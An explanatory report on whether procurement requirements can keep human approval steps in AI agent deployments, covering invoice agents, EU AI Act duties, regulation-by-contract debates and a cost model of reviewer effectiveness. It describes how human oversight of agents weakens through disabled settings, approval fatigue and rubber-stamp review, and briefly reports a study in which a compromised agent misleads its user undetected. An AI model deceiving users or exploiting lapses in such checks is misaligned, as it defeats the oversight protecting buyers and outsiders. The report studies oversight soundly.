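# Whether buyer demand can keep human approval steps in AI agent deployments

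## What approval steps are and how buyers can require them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems, such as sending payments or changing code, rather than only producing text. An approval step is a point where the agent must wait for a person to permit a specific action. For most office uses, no AI law requires such a step. Whether one exists depends largely on what the buyer (the organisation that pays for and uses the agent) asks of the vendor (the organisation that sells it), and then on how the buyer's staff use the product.

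Companies have started to use AI agents to handle suppliers' invoices, and Microsoft sells one in its accounting software, Business Central. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the amounts and line items, matches each invoice to a supplier on the buyer's list, suggests which account to charge and writes a draft. A person must approve the draft before it becomes a purchase invoice, and must also approve any new supplier record that the agent proposes.

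Other agents work later in the process, just before payments go out. Coupa (2026), which sells purchasing and payment software, announced in August that its Payment Batch Creation Agent had run 14 batches in its first five weeks in production, covering 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. The trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* that a human "or a separate system" must still approve the release, so the last check need not involve a person.

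An approval step could therefore come at the incoming email, the new supplier record, the draft or the release, and the choice affects what a reviewer can catch. Someone checking a draft sees one invoice next to one supplier. Coupa's batches averaged about 171 payments and $1.4 million each, and a reviewer who approves a whole batch at once will probably miss the one supplier whose bank details changed last week. PYMNTS expects people to end up handling only unusual cases, such as a changed bank account, an unusually large invoice or a new payee. Requiring approval only for types of action with large or irreversible consequences is called risk tiering.

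### Approval, interruption and later review

"Human oversight" also covers interruption and later review, which are both much weaker than approval when an action cannot be undone. With interruption, a person watches the agent work and can halt it. People in the field call this being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where actions wait for a person. With later review, someone examines what the agent has already done and corrects it.

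Later review is good enough for many mistakes. If an agent charges a hotel bill to the wrong account, a bookkeeper can fix it at the end of the month. But if the agent pays a fraudster, later review comes after the money has gone, and a stop button helps only if somebody is watching just before the payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks a person about an irreversible action it has already taken.

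The same paper warns against treating "human in the loop" as something a system either has or lacks, because the person might be setting a goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of activity or investigating an incident. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, sorted their oversight work into four forms: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the output. Approval of single actions was not a separate category. A request for only "human oversight" is therefore vague, and a vendor could meet it with a stop button and a log.

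What triggers the pause also matters. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around AI models, distinguishes agents that stop before every potentially consequential action from agents that run freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a similar split between checkpoints fixed in advance by the application's specification and requests the agent makes when it is uncertain. Buyers can more easily hold a vendor to a fixed checkpoint, such as "stop before adding a supplier", because anyone can test whether the agent follows it. A rule like "stop when unsure" is harder to enforce because it depends on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which may shift when the vendor updates the model.

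### Having the feature and using it

A vendor may supply a product that can wait for approval but let the buyer run it without waiting. *Externalization in LLM Agents* treats autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and each tool. In Microsoft's invoice agent, approval of the finished draft is mandatory, but review of the incoming email is optional. *Set up Payables Agent*, Microsoft's setup guide, lists email review as a checkbox on the configuration page, and Microsoft notes in its FAQ that users can skip email verification for faster processing.

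*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the mechanisms that make an agent pause and request human input, and that the organisations deploying agents choose which kinds of oversight to apply, according to the risk and reversibility of each action. This division is sensible, but it means that a product certificate or brochure can show only that the approval mechanism exists. Checking whether people use it requires the buyer's settings and records.

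### Where in a purchase a buyer can act

Before a purchase, the buyer describes what the product must do in a specification, which public agencies usually publish. Polsky and Doty (2024) explain in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* that an agency can write standards for human oversight into its requirements whether it requests proposals and compares the bids or goes directly to one supplier in a "sole-source" purchase. For an AI agent that handles invoices, a usable specification would name the actions that must wait for approval (new supplier, changed bank details, any payment above a set sum) and the job titles of the people who may approve them. It would also define what happens when nobody answers, because an agent that treats two hours of silence as consent can act without human approval.

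The buyer next chooses among bidders. It has the most leverage at this stage but often knows the least. Polsky and Doty describe an agency that wanted to compare translation software by accuracy, but one vendor withheld its accuracy figure as proprietary. A vendor could likewise refuse to tell a buyer comparing approval features how often reviewers at other customers reject the agent's proposals. In a sole-source purchase, the buyer has no rival bid to turn to.

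How much a buyer can write into the contract depends on what it is buying. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, advice for public purchasing teams, a team buying an off-the-shelf product can mostly just check how far the vendor's standard terms meet its needs, while a team buying a customised one can add its own requirements. Most buyers of an invoice agent that comes as part of an accounting package are presumably buying off the shelf and so have less influence over the terms. Several governments and coalitions have published model clauses for AI purchases, but the Partnership cautions that even the most stringent contract "is not a failsafe".

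Acceptance testing lets the buyer try the product before agreeing that the vendor has delivered it. A finance department could send its new agent an invoice from a supplier that does not exist, or a genuine-looking one with altered bank details, and see whether the agent stops. A pass only shows how the agent behaved under the settings it had during the test. Administrators of Microsoft's agent, for example, can later change its configuration and attach more permission sets to its account.

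After delivery, whether an approval step stays in place depends largely on who may change the agent's settings. Microsoft gives some users a "Can configure" right and lets others only work with the agent's tasks, for example by reviewing and confirming its steps. Withholding the configuration right from the team under pressure to clear invoices helps protect the buyer's approval step in a way that a contract clause alone cannot.

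Audits come later and are repeated. Microsoft's agent acts under its own user identity and leaves a timeline of every step, which lets an auditor separate its actions from those of employees. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight of their agents remains effective. A log alone may not show this, because it can record that someone clicked "approve" without recording whether they read the request. An auditor could learn more by measuring how long reviewers spend on each request and what share they reject, or by planting a few false invoices and counting how many get approved.

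A buyer can enforce these requirements by withholding payment until the approval step works, or by leaving a vendor that removes it. These sanctions apply only to the vendor, so they don't help if the buyer's own accounts team turns off a working step. When the vendor's staff do the checking as part of a service, the buyer is instead paying for human attention, which it cannot easily observe.

### Who inside the buyer decides

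Different staff within a buyer's organization want different things. Purchasing and legal staff want offers they can compare and a contract that both sides will sign, and their work is mostly over once the agent is running. Security staff worry about the rare bad action, and official advice supports them. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, joined the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in releasing guidance on adopting AI agents. According to the trade outlet TechInformed, the agencies want human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

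The employees who use the agent have to wait for approvals, and their managers may have bought it to save those employees' time. Coupa reports that one customer spent about $27 on AI credits and saved $2,000 in staff costs in a single week. That is a vendor's figure from one customer, but it illustrates the sales case, which is lower staff costs, and each approval reduces the saving a little. The people who write the approval requirement are seldom the ones who face the delays every day, and the employees who do may have access to the checkbox.

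### What the law already requires

The most developed legal duties are in the European Union's AI Act and apply only to "high-risk" systems. Under the main provision, given as amended on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, vendors (which the Act calls providers) must design these systems so that people can monitor them, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them with a stop button or something similar. In the terms used above, this is interruption and later review. The article requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the buyer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A regulator might still interpret the general requirement that oversight match the system's risk and autonomy as requiring approvals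 elsewhere, but this is not explicit in the text.

Buyers, or "deployers", also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They can decide how to organise their own staff for that oversight.

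None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use. An EU amending regulation that took effect a week earlier moved the start to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited delays with technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published one of the standards for high-risk systems. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but vendors and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by August 2030.

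Even in 2028, the invoice agent will probably fall outside the high-risk category. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains that a system counts as high-risk by area if someone uses it for a listed purpose in one of eight fields, including employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list covers screening job applicants but not paying suppliers. Singapore's framework for agents names payments as an irreversible action that calls for a human checkpoint, Fintech News Singapore reported, but the framework is guidance, as is the advice from CISA and its partners. General rules on accounting and fraud may still oblige a company to control who releases its money, whatever software prepares the payment. Otherwise, the buyer decides whether an agent must wait for a person.

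### How a requirement fails

A buyer's demand for human approval may not last once approvals have added expense and delay and competitors have done without them. It can fail in three ways.

The buyer may drop the approval requirement during negotiation or at renewal, or by accepting a cheaper bid without the step. This leaves a trace in the documents, but it can be hard to interpret because dropping an approval is sometimes right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. For example, a company might reasonably stop checking invoices under $200 after a year of clean records. A company that stops because a rival closes its books two days sooner may well give the same explanation, so it matters whether anyone examined the agent's record first.

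Staff may also turn off the approval step while the contract still requires it. They might disable the setting during a busy quarter and never turn it back on, or give the agent standing permission for everything it used to ask about. Someone would have to read the settings and logs to notice the change.

The third failure is the hardest to see, because the step continues as a formality. The agent stops and a person clicks to approve, but without judging the invoice. *Agent-Native Applications* notes that review gets worse when requests are too frequent or rushed. Approval fatigue is the usual name for the decline in attention when someone must approve many actions that are nearly all harmless. The contract, settings and log are all still in order, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says evaluators should measure whether reviewers detect errors and intervene well, rather than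 whether a product has "an approval widget".

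## The arguments for and against regulating through purchasing

Regulation by contract means setting rules for a technology through purchase terms instead of statutes or regulations. McCrudden (2004), in *Using public procurement to achieve social outcomes*, describes the popularity of a similar approach in nineteenth-century Europe and North America, where governments used their contracts to address labour standards and unemployment. He also warns that details of how such schemes operate are often hard to find. People who want to regulate AI this way can therefore cite many precedents, but they have less evidence of how well those precedents worked.

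### Why some lawyers favour it

Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021), in *Procurement as AI Governance*, argue that governments can write AI standards into their contracts, and that these standards work as a kind of "soft law". *The Procurement Path to AI Governance*, their shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, describes a Texas school district that relied partly on a private firm's algorithm to decide which teachers to dismiss. The firm refused to disclose its method. A federal court accepted that the method was a trade secret but still let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. Ben Dor and Coglianese propose that agencies make vendors waive some of this secrecy in the contract, while the vendors still want the sale.

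In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) warn that agencies make policy when they buy software and often don't notice. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, one of their examples is a sentencing tool whose design required a choice about how to treat a defendant's gender. The state seems to have left that choice to the vendor. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make such choices openly and give reasons for them. They also recommend what their abstract calls "contestable design", which exposes a system's value-laden settings and keeps people involved as it develops. Deciding which of an AI agent's actions must wait for a person's approval is a choice of this kind, and the vendor makes it through the default settings if the buyer doesn't.

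Contracts can also be quicker to change than laws and easier to tailor to a particular use. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, point out that US states can change their contract terms under powers they already have, without passing an AI law. Legislation can be much slower, as the EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI show. A benefits agency could require approval before an agent cuts off someone's payments but not before it sends appointment reminders, and the agency could change which actions need approval when it renews the contract.

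Supporters also point to the size of public spending. Kim and Kesari cite a count of 621 state AI contracts in which the ten largest vendors held more than $715 million in potential value. That is a lot of money for a specialist in government software, though probably not for a large AI company.

The most ambitious claim is that purchasing requirements spread safeguards to companies that never asked for them. Ben Dor and Coglianese expect vendors with both public and private customers to find it more efficient to build all their systems to the same standard. They cite data encryption and energy-efficient buildings as fields where this has happened.

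### Companies as regulators

Private firms impose rules through purchasing too. Vandenbergh (2007), in *The New Wal-Mart Effect*, studied 74 large firms in eight retail and industrial sectors and found that 53 percent imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers. The firms with these requirements accounted for $2.2 trillion of the group's $2.8 trillion in sales.

This is surprising at first, because pollution at a supplier's factory harms people outside the purchase, and the buyer has no direct financial reason to count that harm. Vandenbergh attributes much of the change to consumer pressure, which campaign groups organised through boycotts and bad publicity. The hardware chain Home Depot adopted its rules after hundreds of protests, and its rival Lowe's reportedly followed after two phone calls.

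His figures show how many firms adopted requirements, and he treats adequate implementation by suppliers as a separate condition for success. He did not choose the sectors at random, and he found little sign that the requirements reached beyond the firms' direct suppliers. Public protests over how a company approves invoices also seem unlikely, so an approval step that protects outsiders would need pressure from elsewhere, such as voters, courts or insurers.

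Vandenbergh also describes a case from shipping in which an equipment rule was easier to enforce than a limit on conduct. Shipping firms largely failed to comply with treaty limits on the oil that tankers discharged with their ballast water. According to research by Ronald Mitchell, they complied far more often with a requirement to install pollution control equipment. Insurers and the societies that classify ships could add the equipment to their existing checks and withhold papers that a tanker needed to trade. An approval step is partly equipment and partly conduct, so the case suggests that a buyer can check fairly easily that the agent pauses but will have much more trouble making sure that the person reads the request.

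### A test of the claim that requirements spread

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether government purchasing rules for buildings spread to private developers. Some Californian cities had required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED, a points-based certificate from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. The policies in the main comparison did not bind private developers. If the rules spread, private developers in those cities should still have used LEED more than developers elsewhere.

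The data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. The cities that adopted policies were larger, richer and greener to begin with, so simply comparing them with the rest would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel matched cities by population and by the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses, a measure of environmental preferences. This left 26 adopting cities and 180 similar ones without a policy. After matching, the two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education or the number of solar installations, even though they had not been matched on any of these.

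Private developers in the adopting cities registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED per year of the policy than developers in the matched cities. The study reports this as a 30 percent increase, measured against an average total of 7.4 registrations per city. In 80 cities that bordered an adopter but had no policy of their own, the increase was 12 percent compared with 291 matched cities. An adopting city's planning office might have quietly favoured green projects, which could explain an increase in that city but not in its neighbours, where the office had no such power.

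The 30 percent figure is less secure than it looks. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after adoption, the increase was still statistically significant in neighbouring cities but no longer in the adopting cities. This may just reflect the small sample, which had only 26 adopters.

Simcoe and Toffel then looked for the cause. The number of architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam rose by about 22 percent in adopting cities, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Their explanation is that developers had been waiting for trained professionals, while professionals had been waiting for customers. The city's own orders gave the professionals a reason to train, and private developers could then hire them. Two other explanations didn't fit the data. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have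 been larger in greener cities. If they had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper, it should have been smaller in big cities, where competition was already strong. Neither pattern appeared.

The paper warns against assuming the same effect elsewhere. Government is an unusually large customer in construction, accounting for 26 percent of US spending on maintenance and repair work. LEED was also just emerging as the leading standard, so an early push could lead the market to adopt it. Developers also gained from complying. Studies have found that LEED buildings rent for 3 to 5 percent more, while the extra design work and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project.

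Approval steps meet some of these conditions. The technology is young and its standards are unsettled, so large early customers could plausibly influence what vendors build. A vendor that has developed a good approval screen for a government customer has little reason to remove it from the commercial version. But a developer pays most of the cost of a green building once, whereas the user of an agent spends staff time on approvals every day and may be able to turn them off. A green building can also bring in higher rents, while a company earns no similar income from having someone check its payments. The California study therefore supports the idea that the approval feature could spread to other customers, but it gives much less reason to think that they would use it.

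### Why Sanchez-Graells thinks it fails

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, considers regulating AI through purchasing a "regulatory hallucination", meaning that it sounds plausible but is wrong. The phrase comes from the title of his 2024 article *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*. According to Orla Lynskey, who reviewed the article for the legal journal Jotwell, he attacks two assumptions.

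Regulating through purchasing relies partly on the purchasing office being able to control both the vendor and the department that will use the system, but the office normally works for the department. If a welfare department wants software that will clear its backlog, its purchasing staff are badly placed to insist on approvals that slow the software down. Purchasing law also applies mainly before the contract begins. After that, the department and the vendor deal with each other directly and can change how the system works with little input from the purchasing office.

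Financial pressure gives public buyers another reason not to require human approval steps. Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges*, names this pressure as one of the main reasons public authorities adopt new technology. They hope to save money, and approval steps reduce the savings.

Regulating through purchasing also assumes that the buyer makes the rules, but the vendor may end up making them. Government principles for AI tend to be broad (fairness, safety, accountability), and someone has to turn them into technical requirements. Buyers without detailed public guidance fall back on industry standards or, where none exist, on whatever the vendor prefers. Sanchez-Graells calls this "regulatory tunnelling". If a contract requires human approval for "high-impact actions" without listing them, for example, the vendor's engineers would decide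 whether changing a supplier's bank details counts.

*Procuring AI is a risky activity*, an article for the Open Contracting Partnership, compares AI with toys. A school that buys toys doesn't test the paint, because independent laboratories have already done so and the school can look for the safety mark. Governments expect public buyers of AI to do the equivalent of running their own laboratory. The problem may outlast the present shortage of standards, because the risks of an AI system depend heavily on how someone uses it, whereas a laboratory can establish that a paint is safe without knowing which toy it will go on.

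Sanchez-Graells would move the job of regulating AI from buyers to an independent regulator, which would certify standards and decide whether public bodies may deploy a system. Lynskey leaves open whether such a regulator is politically feasible.

### Replies

Vandenbergh answered a version of this criticism in advance. He accepts that private contracts are a flawed way to govern, but argues that they should be compared with the realistic alternatives, which in his field were lax regulation or a market with no environmental terms. The argument applies well to office agents, where approval is usually not required unless a contract requires it. But private rules can also delay or displace public ones, as Vandenbergh acknowledges. A government that can point to a clause in its contracts may feel less need to legislate.

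Small buyers can also pool their expertise. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José launched in 2023, now has members from 900 US government agencies and shares template clauses and questions for vendors. It bars vendors from its procurement committee, which partly addresses the worry about tunnelling. States also buy jointly. In the data that Kim and Kesari cite, more than four in five state AI contracts came through a single cooperative platform, where one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. An approval clause in one of those contracts, good or bad, could reach dozens of governments.

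So far, buyers have made little use of these opportunities. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77 percent were boilerplate, 5.3 percent dealt with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. They interpret this as a sign that states have neglected contracts as a regulatory tool and should use them more. Sanchez-Graells could interpret the same numbers as a sign that buyers can't regulate AI through purchasing.

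Michigan's experience fits his reading better. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's automated system for unemployment benefits wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. The contract for that system had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent performance audits. According to Kim and Kesari, neither did the state's replacement contract, which is worth about $78 million over ten years. If a scandal on that scale did not lead the state to add such provisions, a model clause on a coalition's website may not either.

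### What public buyers manage in practice

The most direct evidence on buyers' capacity comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, for which Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee technology purchasing or governance in seven US cities. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes each and took place between December 2023 and June 2024. The researchers found participants through personal contacts. The sample leans towards large cities, which probably have more expertise than most, so the results may overstate the capacity of local government as a whole.

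Most of the AI that cities use never went through the formal process in which a city publishes its requirements and compares bids. Employees bought cheap tools on a purchasing card, signed up for free ones, accepted donations or joined another government's existing contract. Some vendors added AI features to software the city already had, and staff struggled to turn them off. A clause requiring human approval in the city's standard contract has no effect in these cases, because the city doesn't negotiate a contract.

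When cities did ask questions, vendors often refused to answer. Some declined to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Several city employees told the researchers that they came to regret their contract terms only after problems had appeared and the contract was hard to change. One city could not reach its vendor, then discovered that its contract limited it to five support calls.

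Some buyers were able to refuse a purchase. In one city, where every AI purchase needed approval from an internal review, an IT director turned a vendor down because it claimed that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. These cities differed mainly in who had the authority to reject a purchase, and a city can change that without hiring machine learning experts. This is the best evidence against Sanchez-Graells's more sweeping claims, although it comes from a handful of interviews.

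Authority to refuse helps less if the buyer can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a self-attestation form with 23 open questions that vendors answer about their own products, with no outside check on what they say. The coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete. The researchers interviewed nine people on the vendors' side and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers also scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale.

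Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, including 18 that named a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. The interviews help explain these gaps. Vendors treated the forms partly as advertising because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable registry. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Vendors also feared that competitors would get their answers through public records requests. Some couldn't answer because they had built on another company's model and knew little about how that company had trained it.

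One vendor wrote on its form that it managed algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". The researchers suggest that agencies respond to such an answer by asking what the review involves. That is good advice, because a buyer can't tell from the sentence alone who reviews, how many cases they see in an hour or how often they disagree with the system.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation, provided that buyers add their own audits, pilots or tests. Kim and Kesari would go further and require a fact sheet, along with testing, for contract award and renewal. Without the testing, their proposal would mostly produce more forms like these 39. The two interview studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent, but official reviews elsewhere support their findings. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights'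 report on AI procurement* and other posts on his blog, reports that a UN working group found buyers had little time or space to question vendors' claims. He also reports that Britain's National Audit Office found too few people in government with digital commercial skills.

Even a skilled buyer needs permission to pay more. A review by the Wales Centre for Public Policy concluded that purchasing officers need a clear mandate from politicians before they can accept higher upfront costs for long-term value. According to *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* in Issues in Science and Technology, US contracts generally went to the lowest qualifying bidder under the rules, including, until December 2018, those for information technology. Under such a rule, a vendor that includes human reviewers in its price will tend to lose to one that leaves them out, unless the specification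 requires every bidder to provide them.

### When each side expects a requirement to last

Most of these authors wrote before AI agents were widely on sale, so their arguments need some stretching to yield predictions about approval steps.

If Ben Dor and Coglianese are right, a requirement should last when the buyers who want it make up a large part of the vendor's market and the vendor saves money by building one product for all customers. The requirement should then appear in products sold to customers who never asked for it. The buyers' share of that particular market is what matters. Sanchez-Graells quotes a European Commission figure that puts public purchasing at over 15 percent of the EU's GDP, but that total includes everything from roads to hospital beds, and governments still have little influence over a firm that sells accounting software mainly to companies.

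Simcoe and Toffel's results suggest that regulating through purchasing also depends on customers gaining something themselves by complying. Vandenbergh's cases suggest that when customers don't gain, someone outside the purchase has to keep up the pressure. An approval step that protects the buyer's own money should therefore last longer than one that mainly protects other people.

Sanchez-Graells's argument implies that approval requirements weaken after the contract is signed. The clause stays in the contract, but the department and the vendor loosen the settings and shorten the list of actions that need approval, and the only evidence of compliance comes from the people who would benefit from skipping the approvals. On his view, a check should last if someone independent of both sides can inspect it and stop the system from running, which usually takes a law.

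The most informative cases will be those where a powerful buyer requires human approval but the law does not. If people kept making careful checks for years in such cases, even while competitors offered something faster, Sanchez-Graells is too pessimistic. If the checks survived only where a regulator, court or insurer could penalize skipping them, supporters overestimate what purchasing can do. Failure where the buyer is weak and nobody can see whether the check took place would not help decide between the two sides, because both would expect it.

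## When an approval step is worth its cost to the buyer

Buyers are more likely to keep an approval step that saves them more money than it costs. Having a person approve an AI agent's actions takes staff time and causes delays, but the reviewer stops some harmful actions that would have cost the company money. A buyer that considers only its own finances will keep the step as long as the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the staff time and delays.

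### A simple cost model

Call the chance that an action is harmful p, and the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops d. L is the buyer's average loss when a harmful action goes through. The cost of one review is c, which includes the delay and any good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Approval pays the buyer when

p × d × L > c

The left-hand side is the loss that an average review prevents.

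Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month for a finance department, and one in 1,000 is harmful and would cost the company $5,000. A reviewer checks every action, at $1 per review, and stops 60 percent of the harmful ones. In a typical month, the reviewer would stop six of the ten harmful actions, saving the company $30,000 for $10,000 in review costs.

Now suppose the vendor improves the agent so that only one action in 10,000 is harmful. Review still costs $10,000 a month but saves only $3,000, so the buyer drops it. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $5,000. On these numbers, review costs more than it saves when fewer than about one action in 3,000 is harmful, so a buyer may abandon approvals simply because the agent improved.

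This can be the wrong decision for everyone else. Suppose each harmful action also costs people outside the purchase $45,000, perhaps because the agent sends customers' bank details to a stranger. Reviewing the improved agent's actions then costs $10,000 a month and prevents $30,000 of losses, but nine-tenths of those losses would fall on outsiders, so the buyer has no financial reason to count them. If the courts or bad publicity shifted a little over a quarter of the outsiders' losses onto the buyer, full review would again save the buyer money.

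| Illustrative case | Harmful actions stopped per month | Buyer's saving | Saving including outsiders | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 6 | $30,000 | $300,000 | $10,000 |
| Improved agent | 0.6 | $3,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Original agent, inattentive reviewer (d = 0.1) | 1 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Improved agent, inattentive reviewer | 0.1 | $500 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
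| Improved agent, review of riskiest 5% only | 0.54 | $2,700 | $27,000 | $500 |

### How often reviewers catch errors

For the original agent, review is worth its cost to the buyer only if reviewers catch at least 20 percent of harmful actions, so it matters whether the assumed catch rate of 60 percent is realistic.

Researchers doubted human reviewers before AI agents were widely sold. Green's review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argues that human oversight does not reliably prevent the harms of government algorithms, and that requiring it can make matters worse because an agency can point to the human reviewer when it adopts a flawed system. In the model's terms, d is low, and buyers accept a higher p because they believe d is high.

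Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias persists with AI tools, but its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

Recent experiments with people supervising AI agents give some idea of d. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6 percent of these seven and let through 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.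 They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The catch rate varied a lot between actions, with 88 percent approving an unrequested call to the airport but only 21 percent approving a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some may have thought the call was a good idea, so the average may understate how often people would stop something plainly harmful.

Errors that look like good work are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six small programming tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Although warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 such defects with usable results (39 percent). In 79 percent of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence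 at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skilled programmers fixed 57 percent and beginners 17 percent, but only seven participants were skilled programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A better display may not help reviewers much. In the last of three studies in Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. The study compared the usual log of the agent's steps with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73 percent with the log and 77 percent with the new display, which means little with so few participants. The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new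 display, perhaps because it put green check marks next to requirements that the agent had wrongly counted as met.

An attacker who has compromised an agent can make it mislead its user, and people then do far worse. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which fewer than one participant in ten noticed.

In these studies, d was roughly 40 to 60 percent for ordinary errors, so the example's 60 percent is at the optimistic end. But between about 40 percent and two-thirds of the work participants saw was harmful or faulty, while a reviewer in a finance department might see one faulty item in a thousand. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research which found that people monitoring for a signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. Attention may also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that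 participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from just six people.

If reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful actions (d) as those actions become rarer (p), the case for requiring review to protect outsiders also gets weaker. With the improved agent and a reviewer who catches only 10 percent of harmful actions, review costs $10,000 a month and prevents $5,000 of losses, including losses to outsiders. A law that forced the buyer to keep the step would waste money unless it also made reviewers more attentive.

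Careful review is expensive because it takes time. If a reviewer costs $45 an hour, the $1 in the example pays for 80 seconds. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action, which would cost 10 cents. The technology workers needed nearly four minutes per answer, which would cost about $2.90, more than the $2.70 that a review of the original agent would save the buyer at their catch rate. In the programming study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) sensibly recommends that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene meaningfully, but nearly all of these requirements raise c.

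People can still help an agent avoid mistakes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people complete eight web tasks alone and watch recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing another eight, skipping ahead when they disagreed with it. Supervision helped them avoid manipulative page designs but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people did not improve as much at stopping such actions once they appeared. Planning with the agent seems to lower p more than it raises d, so a buyer may get more from a reviewer's time before the agent starts work.

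### Reviewing only the riskiest actions

Risk tiering, or reviewing only the riskiest actions, can make an approval step worth its cost to the buyer even when having a perfect reviewer check every action would not be. Suppose that 5 percent of the improved agent's actions, such as adding suppliers and changing bank details, account for 90 percent of the harm. Reviewing only those 500 actions costs $500 a month and prevents $2,700 of the buyer's losses. Outsiders lose little when the other 9,500 actions go unreviewed. Reviewing those too would cost another $9,500 and prevent only $3,000 more in losses, including outsiders' losses.

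Tiering might also keep reviewers alert. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes until the number of requests passes a set capacity, then becomes less reliable with each additional request. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64 percent of the actions let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that reviewing fewer actions could be safer, but not how many it is best to review.

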